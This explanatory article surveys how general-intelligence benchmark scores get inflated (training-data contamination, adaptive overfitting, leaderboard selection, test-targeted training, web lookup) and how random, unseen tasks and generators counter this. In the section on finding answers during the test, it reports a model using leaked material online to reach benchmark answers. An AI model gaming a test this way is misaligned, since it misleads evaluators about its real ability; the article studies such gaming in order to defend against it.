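# Randomly sampled and unseen tasks as a defence against gaming in general-intelligence benchmarks

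## What a general-intelligence benchmark is meant to show

A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems with one another and with people. A score on a general-intelligence benchmark is meant to indicate how a system would do on tasks that nobody prepared it for. A fixed public list of tasks tends to become a worse indicator over time, because developers see the tasks, models train on them, and scores can rise with little change in general ability. Test-makers' two main defences are to draw tasks at random from a large space of possible tasks and to keep tasks unseen by the model and its developers.

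Both defences protect the inference from a system's performance on the tasks in a test to its performance on tasks outside it. If a system solves 62 of 100 puzzles, people mostly want to know how it would do on the next hundred, and perhaps on quite different kinds of problems. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of some wider quantity.

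A bank that wants software to read handwritten cheques can test it on handwritten cheques, so it has to infer little from a good score. Chollet (2019) accepts such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, where he regards performance on a task as a proper measure if and only if the task, as first specified, is the end goal. The tasks in a test of general intelligence are never the end goal, so the test's value depends almost entirely on whether ability on other tasks can be inferred from the score.

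Chess is his main example of the inference failing. In the 1970s many researchers thought that chess required the full range of human reasoning, because human players use planning, learning and much else. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by other means, and neither the program nor the knowledge its engineers had gained carried over to anything except similar board games. A high rating is fair evidence that a person has the ability to learn, because people must learn chess to play it well, but it is poor evidence that a program has that ability if its skill came from its programmers.

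Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. He defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual perform well across a range of information-processing tasks. Testers cannot observe this property directly, so they have to infer it from performance on a selection of tasks. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adopts the same division. It warns that task-level evaluation alone risks focusing on isolated successes and providing little information about how a system copes with variation and change.

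### Tasks, instances and generators

A maze puzzle can serve to fix the vocabulary. The player sees a maze and must give the shortest route from entrance to exit.

- A *task* is a problem together with a way of scoring the answer.
- A *task family* is a set of problems that share one underlying rule or skill. All shortest-route maze puzzles form a task family.
- An *instance* is one concrete problem from a family, such as a particular 20-by-20 maze with every wall in place.
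- The *task space* is the whole set of tasks from which a test could come. It might contain only mazes, or mazes along with arithmetic stories and hundreds of other families.
- A *generator* is a program or procedure that produces tasks from a task space according to some distribution. A maze generator might pick a size between 10 and 50 squares a side and then place the walls.
- A *seed* is the number that fixes the generator's random choices. Seed 4182 always gives the same maze, and seed 4183 gives another.

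A tester can choose the seed after the developers have handed over a finished system, and publish it afterwards so that others can rebuild the same test.

A new instance of a familiar task is much less novel than a new family of tasks. *Continual-ARC* (2026) scores the two separately. The benchmark builds on the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids from a few examples. After a system has worked through a long stream of these puzzles, the testers freeze it and give it new instances of puzzles from the stream, with new grids but the same rules, as well as 100 puzzles that were not in the stream. The paper counts success on the new instances as memorisation and only success on the 100 other puzzles as generalisation. By this standard, a system that has practised on mazes and then solves a new maze has remembered something useful but has not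 yet shown that it can handle a new kind of problem.

### Evaluation as sampling

Hernández-Orallo gives the inference behind a score a mathematical form. Let M be the set of problems that define what a test is about, and let D(μ) be the probability, or weight, of each problem μ in M. Let R(π, μ) be the result that system π obtains on problem μ. The average-case performance of the system is then

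Φ(π) = Σ D(μ) · E[R(π, μ)],

where the sum runs over every problem in M and E stands for the expected value, since a system may answer differently on different attempts.

Suppose a task space holds mazes, arithmetic stories and word puzzles with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. A system that solves 90% of the mazes, 60% of the stories and 10% of the word puzzles has a true score of 65%. With weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, the same system scores 41%. The choice of distribution therefore partly defines what the test measures, and every task generator uses some distribution, even if its designer gave the choice little thought. There is also no neutral choice. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no method beats any other on average over all possible problems, under certain distributions close to uniform. Hernández-Orallo answers that real problems do not follow those distributions, so some methods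 can be better than others.

A tester can rarely run every problem in M and has to select n of them. Drawing them at random according to D makes the selection unpredictable, whereas developers would specialise in the n most probable problems if testers chose those. Hernández-Orallo adds that a plain random draw is usually not the most efficient method. Testers can often learn more from the same number of problems by sampling across groups of similar problems and reweighting the results, or by concentrating on the range of difficulty where the system sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

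For n independently drawn tasks, each simply right or wrong, the uncertainty that comes from the luck of the draw has a simple formula. If p is the share of tasks solved, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 100, this gives 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the test were repeated with new draws, about two thirds of the scores would fall within 5 points of the true value and about 95% within 10 points. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula by assuming that a test's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption is useful but not literally true for a handwritten test, and it becomes close to literally true when the tasks come from a generator with a very large output.

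The formula also holds only if the tasks are independent, and instances of one family often are not. If a test has ten families of ten instances each, and a system solves either all or none of the instances in each family, the hundred results carry only as much information as ten. The standard error at p = 0.5 is then about 16 points instead of 5. Miller gives a correction for clustered questions like these. A claim about general ability depends heavily on the number of families in the test, and adding more instances of one family, such as mazes, does little to support it.

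### Benchmark gaming

A standard error accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. It doesn't account for any way the developers, or the training process, had of preparing for the sample. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Chollet makes the same point about AI without naming the law. He argues that once a team has settled on an objective, both gradient descent (the automatic adjustment of a model during training) and human researchers will take whatever shortcuts satisfy it. He cites Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often so specialised that nobody can use them on the real problem behind the contest.

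*Benchmark gaming* means raising a benchmark score, on purpose or not, without a matching rise in the ability that the benchmark should measure. Hard-coding the answers is gaming. So is trying twenty versions of a system, keeping the one with the best test score and reporting that score in good faith. Intent doesn't matter because an inflated score misleads readers to the same extent either way. Whether something is gaming also depends on the claim being made. Practising on mazes in a way that improves only maze-solving is gaming if the claim concerns general intelligence, but not if it concerns mazes.

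Prior knowledge is one of two ways Chollet describes to "buy" a score without general ability. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogy questions like those in IQ tests. In Chollet's view, when developers can study the questions, work out a general solution and write it into a program, the developers, not the program, have solved the test. Hernández-Orallo likewise complains that public problem sets often evaluate the researchers rather than their systems. He describes an extreme form, the "big switch", in which a program recognises the problem and runs a ready-made solution for it.

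The other way is training data. Chollet imagines a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles each new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game. Adding entries would not improve its ability to generalise, which depends on how it measures similarity.

### Who may know a task in advance

Whether a task is new depends on whose experience one considers. Chollet distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, which is success in situations the system itself has not met, from *developer-aware generalisation*, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers had met. Machine learning researchers usually measure the first by training a model on one set of examples and testing it on another. Chollet notes that the two are the same if one treats the developers as part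 of the system.

The difference is clearest for a program that learns nothing, such as a standard shortest-path algorithm. Considered apart from its author, the algorithm looks like a perfect generaliser, because it solves every maze without prior exposure to any. Chollet would deny that it generalises at all, as he does for a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness, because nothing in the next case could be new to its author. He also grades generalisation by how much new cases differ from earlier ones. *Local* generalisation covers new points from a known distribution, such as new mazes from a familiar generator. *Broad* generalisation covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. *Extreme* generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. His ideal benchmark of general intelligence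 would contain no test task that either the system or its developers knew beforehand.

The test designers' knowledge matters too. They may leak a task, or choose tasks with the known weaknesses of current systems in mind. Sometimes they also develop the systems being tested. Hernández-Orallo observes that research teams often pick the problems on which they test their own methods, which can turn an apparent average-case evaluation into a best-case one.

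A handwritten test hides its tasks from the model and its developers while it stays secret, but its authors know every item. A fresh random draw hides the particular task from the authors too, provided the tester fixes the seed only after the system is final. But anyone with a copy of the generator knows which families of tasks to expect and can practise on them without limit, whereas a secret handwritten test can include whole families the developers have never seen.

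### Breadth of performance as the target

Some researchers doubt that tests should try to measure intelligence. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that intelligence has no stable definition and that scores on intelligence-style benchmarks predict practical performance poorly. They find three assumptions behind such benchmarks: that a system should do well across many tasks (*generality*), that some fixed set of tasks can represent its capability (*stability*), and that a real inner property called intelligence explains a system's results (*realism*). They would keep generality and drop the other two.

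Their evidence includes a comparison of language models on ARC-AGI and on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A model that does better on one does not reliably do better on the other. This is hard to interpret, since popular votes are a doubtful measure of competence and the mismatch could count against either benchmark. They also offer a thought experiment about engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises for a fixed pair of sports and fails at the third, while another optimises for all three and succeeds. But the second engineer knew all three sports from the start, so the example supports preparing broadly without showing how the robots would do at a fourth sport.

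Mathematically, Dhar and colleagues are closer to the older view than their framing suggests. They define generality as expected performance over tasks drawn from an environment Q, which is Hernández-Orallo's average in different notation. They then argue, reasonably, that an average is not enough, because one system may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, and they propose to plot success against difficulty. They also claim that, for n tasks with m examples each, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), but their own preceding inequality contains a separate term that shrinks only with n. More examples of the same tasks do not reduce that term, for the same reason that ten thousand mazes give no information about arithmetic stories.

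Dhar and colleagues disagree with Chollet mainly about practice. If Q describes the work that a system will actually do, training on every part of Q raises both the score and the system's usefulness, so Dhar and colleagues have no reason to object to it. Chollet's complaint about broad multi-task benchmarks is that developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare for each one, so the score shows little about performance on other tasks. Dhar and colleagues seem right where someone can write down a fair approximation of Q, but a benchmark of general intelligence is meant to show how a system would perform where nobody can.

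Chollet's own approach is weak on breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about artificial general intelligence, warns that a definition built closely around one class of abstraction puzzle may measure aptitude for that class. Chollet conceded much of this when he introduced ARC. He asked the makers of any such benchmark to establish by experiment how success on it relates to success on a range of real-world tasks, and listed the lack of such a study among ARC's weaknesses.

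## How fixed tests get leaked, memorised and overfitted

Scores on a fixed test can become inflated in four main ways. The test's tasks or answers can enter a model's training data, which is *contamination*. Developers can repeatedly use the scores to choose between versions of a system, which is *adaptive overfitting*. They can also train a model on material that resembles the test but doesn't include it. And a system with web access can look up the answers during the test. These often happen together, and someone who sees only the final score usually can't tell them apart.

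### Contamination of training data

Developers train language models on very large collections of text, much of it from the web. Public benchmarks are also on the web, often in several copies, so test questions and answers can enter the training data by accident. Training on them makes the model more likely to produce the right answers, whether or not it could have worked them out. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but this filter misses reworded copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many such copies in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, despite its developers' strong efforts to filter out duplicates.

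Contamination should show up as a gap between a model's score on the old test and its score on new questions of equal difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measures this gap with GSM1k, a newly written counterpart to GSM8k, the public set of school-maths word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Human annotators saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps, without help from any language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers removed another 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, which left 1,205.

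The comparison depends on the two tests being equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models that predated GSM8k scored about the same on both tests.

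Some models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems. For a model that solves about 70% of each test, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of 8 points is unlikely to be chance, but a drop of 2 or 3 points in a single model could easily be. The results across related models are better evidence, because nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of 2024 showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve such problems anyway than that their developers had kept the data cleaner. Their reason is that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap.

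A model that shows a gap may still be able to solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model, lost 6% but solved more than half of them. A gap also doesn't prove contamination. Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8k questions, as a rough sign of whether it had seen them. This measure had a modest rank correlation of 0.36 with the gap (the paper's abstract gives the same number as a squared correlation). One family of models had a few GSM8k problems in its published training data but showed almost no gap.

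Another way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ended, which takes less work than commissioning a matching test like GSM1k. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, allows this comparison because it records when each problem appeared. ICLR Blogposts' *The Illusion of Mastery* points to results in which GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model did considerably worse on problems that appeared after their training data ended. Contamination would produce this drop, but the later problems might also be harder, so the evidence is weaker than that from GSM1k.

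### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a real report of a bug or missing feature, along with the code from before programmers addressed it. Hidden tests then check the model's changes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after software engineers had screened an earlier version for unfair problems, and scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it.

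One reason is that models had seen problems in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. For at least some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or word-for-word details of the problem. GPT-5 had been given the fix and might have revealed parts of it in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't report how many or estimate how many points this added to any score.

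The other reason is that many problems had faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. OpenAI selected these problems because a model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% rate may not apply to the whole set. Still, the review implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, are faulty.

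Faulty tests lower scores, but prior exposure can help a model pass them. The hidden tests for one problem required a new parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which release of the software had introduced it. A good programmer without that knowledge would probably have failed. If no system could pass the 82 faulty problems without prior knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. This ceiling is approximate, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and some may be passable without prior knowledge. But it suggests that further gains near the top would reflect exposure more than programming ability. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress,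 now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

New problems would remove the advantage of prior exposure, but they would not fix the scoring, which needs its own checks.

### Adaptive overfitting

Scores can rise without any leak. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a system, each with a true score of 50%, and tests them all on 100 questions. The versions make their errors independently. Each score again has a standard error of 5 points, and the team keeps the best version. The expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.87, so the expected best score is

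50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59%.

The chosen version should score about 50% on a fresh test, like the other 19. Its reported score is nearly two standard errors above its true score, even though no question leaked and no model learned anything from the test.

Testing more versions increases the inflation, but only slowly. With 1,000 versions, the expected best score is about 66%. Using more questions reduces the inflation, so with 20 versions and 1,000 questions the expected best score is about 53%. Giving every version its own new set of 100 questions would not help, because the team would still be choosing the luckiest of 20 scores. The remedy is to test the winner again on questions that played no part in the choice.

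The example is somewhat extreme because it assumes independent errors, whereas versions of one system tend to fail on the same questions. If the scores of any two versions have correlation ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it falls from about 9 points to 7 when ρ is 0.5 and to 3 when ρ is 0.9. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how large a lead a developer needs after privately trying several versions. In its examples, 27 related versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

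The right correlation is hard to know. In one family of small models, Yang and Chen measured 0.90 across all the questions of two tests combined but only 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The smaller test had few questions, so it contributed most of the random variation in that average, and the versions' results agreed less on it. When they treated whole subjects, rather than single questions, as randomly sampled, the figure rose to 0.92. Outsiders can't measure the correlation for versions that a developer never released.

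The top score on a public leaderboard is also the highest of many noisy scores, even if nobody tests versions in private. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) propose a correction for this selection effect. Across 14 benchmarks, it changes the top model's score by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that in 391 of them the gap was too small to be statistically convincing, even before any allowance for hidden selection.

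### The Ladder

A developer who sees each score before preparing the next entry can learn much more from the scores than one who only picks the best of 20 finished versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how this could happen in competitions such as Kaggle's, where participants submit answers, the site hides the correct answers, and a leaderboard shows the scores.

If every answer is yes or no, a participant can submit many sets of random guesses, keep the sets that get more than half the answers right, and answer each question by a majority vote among them. The vote combines the sets' slight advantages, so the final entry does well on the questions behind the leaderboard but no better than chance on any others. With *k* submissions and *n* hidden answers, the score is inflated in proportion to √(k/n), so four times as many submissions give twice the inflation. If the participant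 just kept the best set of guesses, the inflation would grow only with √(log(k)/n).

The Ladder limits how much the leaderboard reveals. It works as follows:

1. The leaderboard stores the participant's best score so far.
2. When a new entry arrives, it computes the new score without showing it.
3. If the new score beats the stored one by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of that margin, and stores it as the new best.
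4. Otherwise, it shows the old score again.

If the stored score is 71% and the margin is 1 point, entries scoring 70.2%, 71.4% and 71.9% all receive the reply "71%", while an entry scoring 72.3% receives "72%". Random guesses soon stop producing new replies, so the participant can't tell which sets of guesses were lucky.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best score is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, however the participant chooses each entry. They also prove that no method can bring the worst-case error below the order of √(log(k)/n). The guarantee is possible because the Ladder tracks only the best result so far, while an ordinary leaderboard is meant to give an accurate score for every entry.

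Blum and Hardt then simulated the majority-vote attack with 4,000 hidden answers behind the leaderboard and 8,000 more as an independent check. Ordinary scores became badly inflated as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. The Ladder calculated its margin as one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the best earlier one. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest, like some other fixed tests, had little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition.

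The protection weakens when a leaderboard reports on several tasks at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) considers leaderboards that show a new result only if no earlier entry did at least as well on every task. An entry can therefore qualify by improving on one task while getting worse on another, so a long series of entries can keep revealing information about the test. Simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks inflated the best scores and led to the wrong choice of best model.

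### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena) is a leaderboard based on popular votes. Visitors type their own questions and vote between two anonymous answers, and the votes produce a rating similar to a chess rating. People ask new questions every day, so there is no fixed list to memorise. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could still select their results by testing many versions privately and publishing only one. It identifies 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

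To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their simulation of the effect is less useful because the text gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

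Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much ratings vary. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. An 11-point gain would let a model win about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal one, compared with 64% for a 100-point gain. Arena also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It said that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, that helping companies find their best model is good, and that fresh votes after release remove the bias.

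They seem right about the simulation, and right that selection can find a better model. If the versions in the best-of-20 example differed in true ability as much as their scores varied by luck, about half of the winner's lead would be real. Their reply about overlapping margins of error is weaker. The overlap confirms that the two copies differed only by luck, but a company allowed to publish the luckier result benefits from that luck. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the operators avoided this point in their first public statements and that hiding the other scores deprives the public of useful information.

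LMArena's September 2025 policy still lets companies test several versions of a model privately, but it marks the released model's rating as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. This is close to the right remedy, because fresh votes test the model again after the company has chosen which version to release. But if 3,000 votes from before release stay in the average with 2,000 new ones, roughly 60% of the gain from choosing a version that scored well by luck remains. The policy also lets companies keep the scores of discarded versions private, so readers can't tell how many versions a company tested to get its published rating.

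### Training aimed at the test

A team can keep every test question out of its training data and still train on thousands of questions with the same format and subject matter. The model then learns what scores well on the test, such as a style of answer, a usual number of steps or a few standard tricks. Its scores rise on that test and similar ones, but change much less on other tasks.

Singh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected examples), keeping the total amount of training fixed while varying the share of data from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is not reliable evidence about votes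 by people. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training on material from a test's source can raise the score on that test far more than performance on other tasks.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* makes the same comparison in a second, more tightly controlled experiment, in which models received extra training on reworded test questions. Accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, rose by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control test stayed flat. Training on reworded questions from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, also raised scores on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, so at least some of what the models learned from MBPP was useful beyond the target test. The paper recommends that developers always report a control test from the same field alongside the main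 one. This is a good check if the developers have not also trained for the control test.

Outsiders have trouble detecting this kind of training, because a search for leaked questions may find none. One of the models with the largest gaps on GSM1k showed little sign of having seen the GSM8k questions. Its developers had trained it using a second model that graded each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grading passed on the kinds of reasoning that score well on GSM8k. They also suggest that some developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

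An ICLR blog post argues much more broadly that developers tailor the later stages of training to fixed tests, and that this explains why models with excellent scores can fail at simple practical work. It bases this claim partly on an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The explanation is plausible, but an interview is weak evidence for it, and the post offers no experiment that separates this cause from others.

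Random new instances give little protection here, because practice on a task family makes its next instance familiar too.

### Finding answers during the test

Many current systems can search the web while they work, so they may find a test question and its answer online even if the question was absent from their training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) studies this problem in systems that search and read many pages before they answer. A system could retrieve answers from the web for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions.

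Training a model before a benchmark is released doesn't prevent this, because the model can still look up the answers once someone has posted them. The same model may also score higher next year than it does now only because more copies of the answers have appeared online, which makes old and new results hard to compare.

A benchmark that tests web search can't block all web access. BrowseComp, for example, asks for facts that are hard to find online. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had used leaked material to reach some BrowseComp answers. An improved check found 11 such cases in one configuration. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran these questions, the model still answered 8 correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 5 correctly on the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62%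 to 82.07%.

These corrections are small, and the reruns show that a system that found a leaked answer could often have solved the question without it. But the corrections cover only the cases that Anthropic's check detected, and the check had missed some before. Leaks could affect scores much more on a test whose answers are more widely copied, as MedMCQA suggests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends that testers block access to known copies of the test, keep full records of what a system searched for and read, and use private or newly generated questions.

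### Which routes fresh tasks close

The table assumes that the tester creates or draws the tasks only after the developers have finished the system.

| Route | What fresh tasks close | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination of training data | The model can't have trained on the exact tasks or their answers. | The model may have trained on very similar tasks, including reworded versions of older ones. |
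| Adaptive overfitting | A new draw after the final choice of version removes the lucky part of the score. | If developers choose the best of several scores and report it without another draw, the score stays inflated, even if every draw was fresh. |
| Training aimed at the test | New instances of a known task family close almost nothing. Unseen task families make preparation harder. | Developers can practise on every family they expect, or on the generator itself. |
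| Finding answers during the test | No ready-made answer is online, provided that the tasks stay unpublished until the test is over. | The system may still find worked solutions to similar tasks. |

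## Generating new instances of known kinds of task

An instance generator produces new problems from a task family that its designer already understands, such as mazes or two-step arithmetic word problems. This is the easiest way to get tasks that no model has seen, because one template or short program can generate millions.

### From a template to two instances

Here is a template for an arithmetic story, with a slot for each part that can change:

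*{name} bakes {t} trays of {n} rolls, sells {s} of them and packs the rest into bags of {b}. How many bags does {name} fill?*

A generator turns the template into a question with a known answer as follows:

1. The tester supplies a seed.
2. The generator picks a name from a list and a number for each slot. In this example, t runs from 3 to 9, n from 6 to 24 and s from 10 to 60, while b is 4, 5 or 6.
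3. It checks that the numbers make sense. Some rolls must remain after the sale, and they must fill a whole number of bags. If the check fails, the generator returns to step 2.
4. It computes the answer, (t × n − s)/b.
5. It writes the values into the template and stores the answer separately for scoring.

Suppose one seed gives the name Maria, 5 trays of 12 rolls, 20 rolls sold and bags of 5. Maria has 60 − 20 = 40 rolls left, so the check passes. The question is "Maria bakes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 of them and packs the rest into bags of 5. How many bags does Maria fill?", and the answer is 8.

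Another seed gives the name Omar, 7 trays of 9 rolls, 25 rolls sold and bags of 4. That leaves 38 rolls, which don't divide evenly by 4, so the generator draws again. This time it gets 7 trays of 16 rolls, 40 sold and bags of 6. Omar has 72 rolls left, so the answer is 12.

The check affects which questions the test contains. The generator picks the three bag sizes equally often, but about a quarter of the draws with bags of 4 leave a whole number of bags, compared with about a sixth of those with bags of 6. As a result, roughly 41% of the finished questions have bags of 4 and 27% have bags of 6. This hardly matters for rolls, but in a family where difficult instances fail the check more often than easy ones, it would make the test easier than its designer intended.

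A tester can make the problems harder by widening the ranges or by adding steps, such as a sentence in which Omar gives two bags away. Larger numbers mainly make the arithmetic harder, while extra steps give the solver more to keep track of, so the two changes test somewhat different skills.

Educational testers worked this way long before language models existed. In *automatic item generation*, a specialist writes a template for an exam question and a computer fills it in many times, so that people who sit the exam on different days get different questions of similar difficulty. Keeping the difficulty similar is the hard part, because new numbers can make a question easier or harder in ways the template's author did not expect.

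### Generators for grid puzzles

Many tasks can't be written as a sentence with blanks, so the designer writes a program to generate them. Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, provides a generator for each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the coloured-grid benchmark. In one puzzle, the input grid shows three pink rectangles, some of them hollow, on a cyan background. The solver has to draw a green border around each rectangle and colour the holes yellow. The generator picks sizes and positions for the rectangles, starts again if any overlap, cuts the holes, and draws the input and output grids together. It doesn't have to solve the puzzle, because it placed the rectangles and holes itself. Moffitt found that writing a generator was usually much easier than writing a program that solves the same puzzle.

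A generator can produce too narrow a range of examples. If this one made only solid rectangles, a solver could pass without learning how to handle a hole. Moffitt guards against this by finding settings that make each generator reproduce every original example of its puzzle.

A generator can also be too broad. RE-ARC, an earlier set of generators for the same 400 puzzles, varies things that the original examples keep constant, such as the size of the grid or the number of rectangles. This serves its purpose of providing more varied training material, but it can change the rule that a solver would reasonably infer. When Moffitt ran solution programs from another project, BARC, on the generated examples, they succeeded on 3.7% of RE-ARC's and all of ARC-GEN's.

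New instances are very good at exposing stored answers. Google used ARC-GEN in a 2025 contest for the shortest programs that solve the 400 puzzles. Contestants could have stored each puzzle's few published output grids in compressed form instead of implementing its rule, so the organisers checked every entry against hundreds of generated examples per puzzle, about 100,000 in all. A program that stored that many grids would be far too long to win.

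For some tasks, it is hard to tell whether an instance has a solution. *The Illusion of Mastery* (ICLR Blogposts) describes two automatic checks. KUMO, a set of deduction games, uses a logic solver to confirm that the evidence in each game leads to an answer. MCU, which tests agents in Minecraft, runs each generated starting position in the game and uses a language model to repair any that cause an error.

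Mistakes that get past such checks don't average out over more instances. If a generator computes the wrong answer for 4% of its instances, a perfect solver will score about 96% however many it attempts. Human-written tests can also contain systematic errors of this kind, as the faulty hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified showed, although the same post says they don't.

### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

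The best-known experiment with templates is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025). They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the public set of school-maths problems, into templates and generated 50 instances of each. This gave 50 sets of 100 questions, with one instance of every template in each set. They read ten random instances per template and reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two of the tested models had answered correctly. The 25 models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-preview and many small open models.

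Most models did worse on the new instances than on the originals, with losses ranging from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for an early Mistral model. New names alone made little difference. Gemma2-9b-it, a small Google model, scored 87.0% on the 100 original questions, 88.6% with new names, 83.1% with new numbers and 79.1% with both. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the losses. They also hypothesised, more broadly, that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

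They then changed the templates themselves. Adding one clause to each question lowered Gemma2-9b-it's score from 79.1% to 68.1%, and adding two lowered it to 41.8%. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 94.9% to 93.9% and then to 88.0%. In another version they added irrelevant remarks, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. Remarks like this lowered GPT-4o's score by 32 points, although new names and numbers had barely lowered it.

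The paper also treated the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* replied that chance would produce such variation. Llama3-8b-instruct averaged 74.6%, and a model with that success rate on 100 independent questions would have a standard deviation of 4.4 points from one set to the next. The observed figure was 2.9, probably because every set used the same 100 templates, so no set could by chance contain more of the difficult ones than another.

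The post's other objection is to the size of the numbers. In the paper's example template, a woman has some toys, buys a tube of bouncy balls, and ends up with a stated total. The original question has a total of 62 and a tube of 14 balls, but the template allows only totals of at least 100 and tubes of at least 85, so it could never have generated that question. The ICLR blog post estimated the effect from a separate experiment on addition. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That difference of 4.5 points is not far short of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although one template doesn't show what happened in the other 99.

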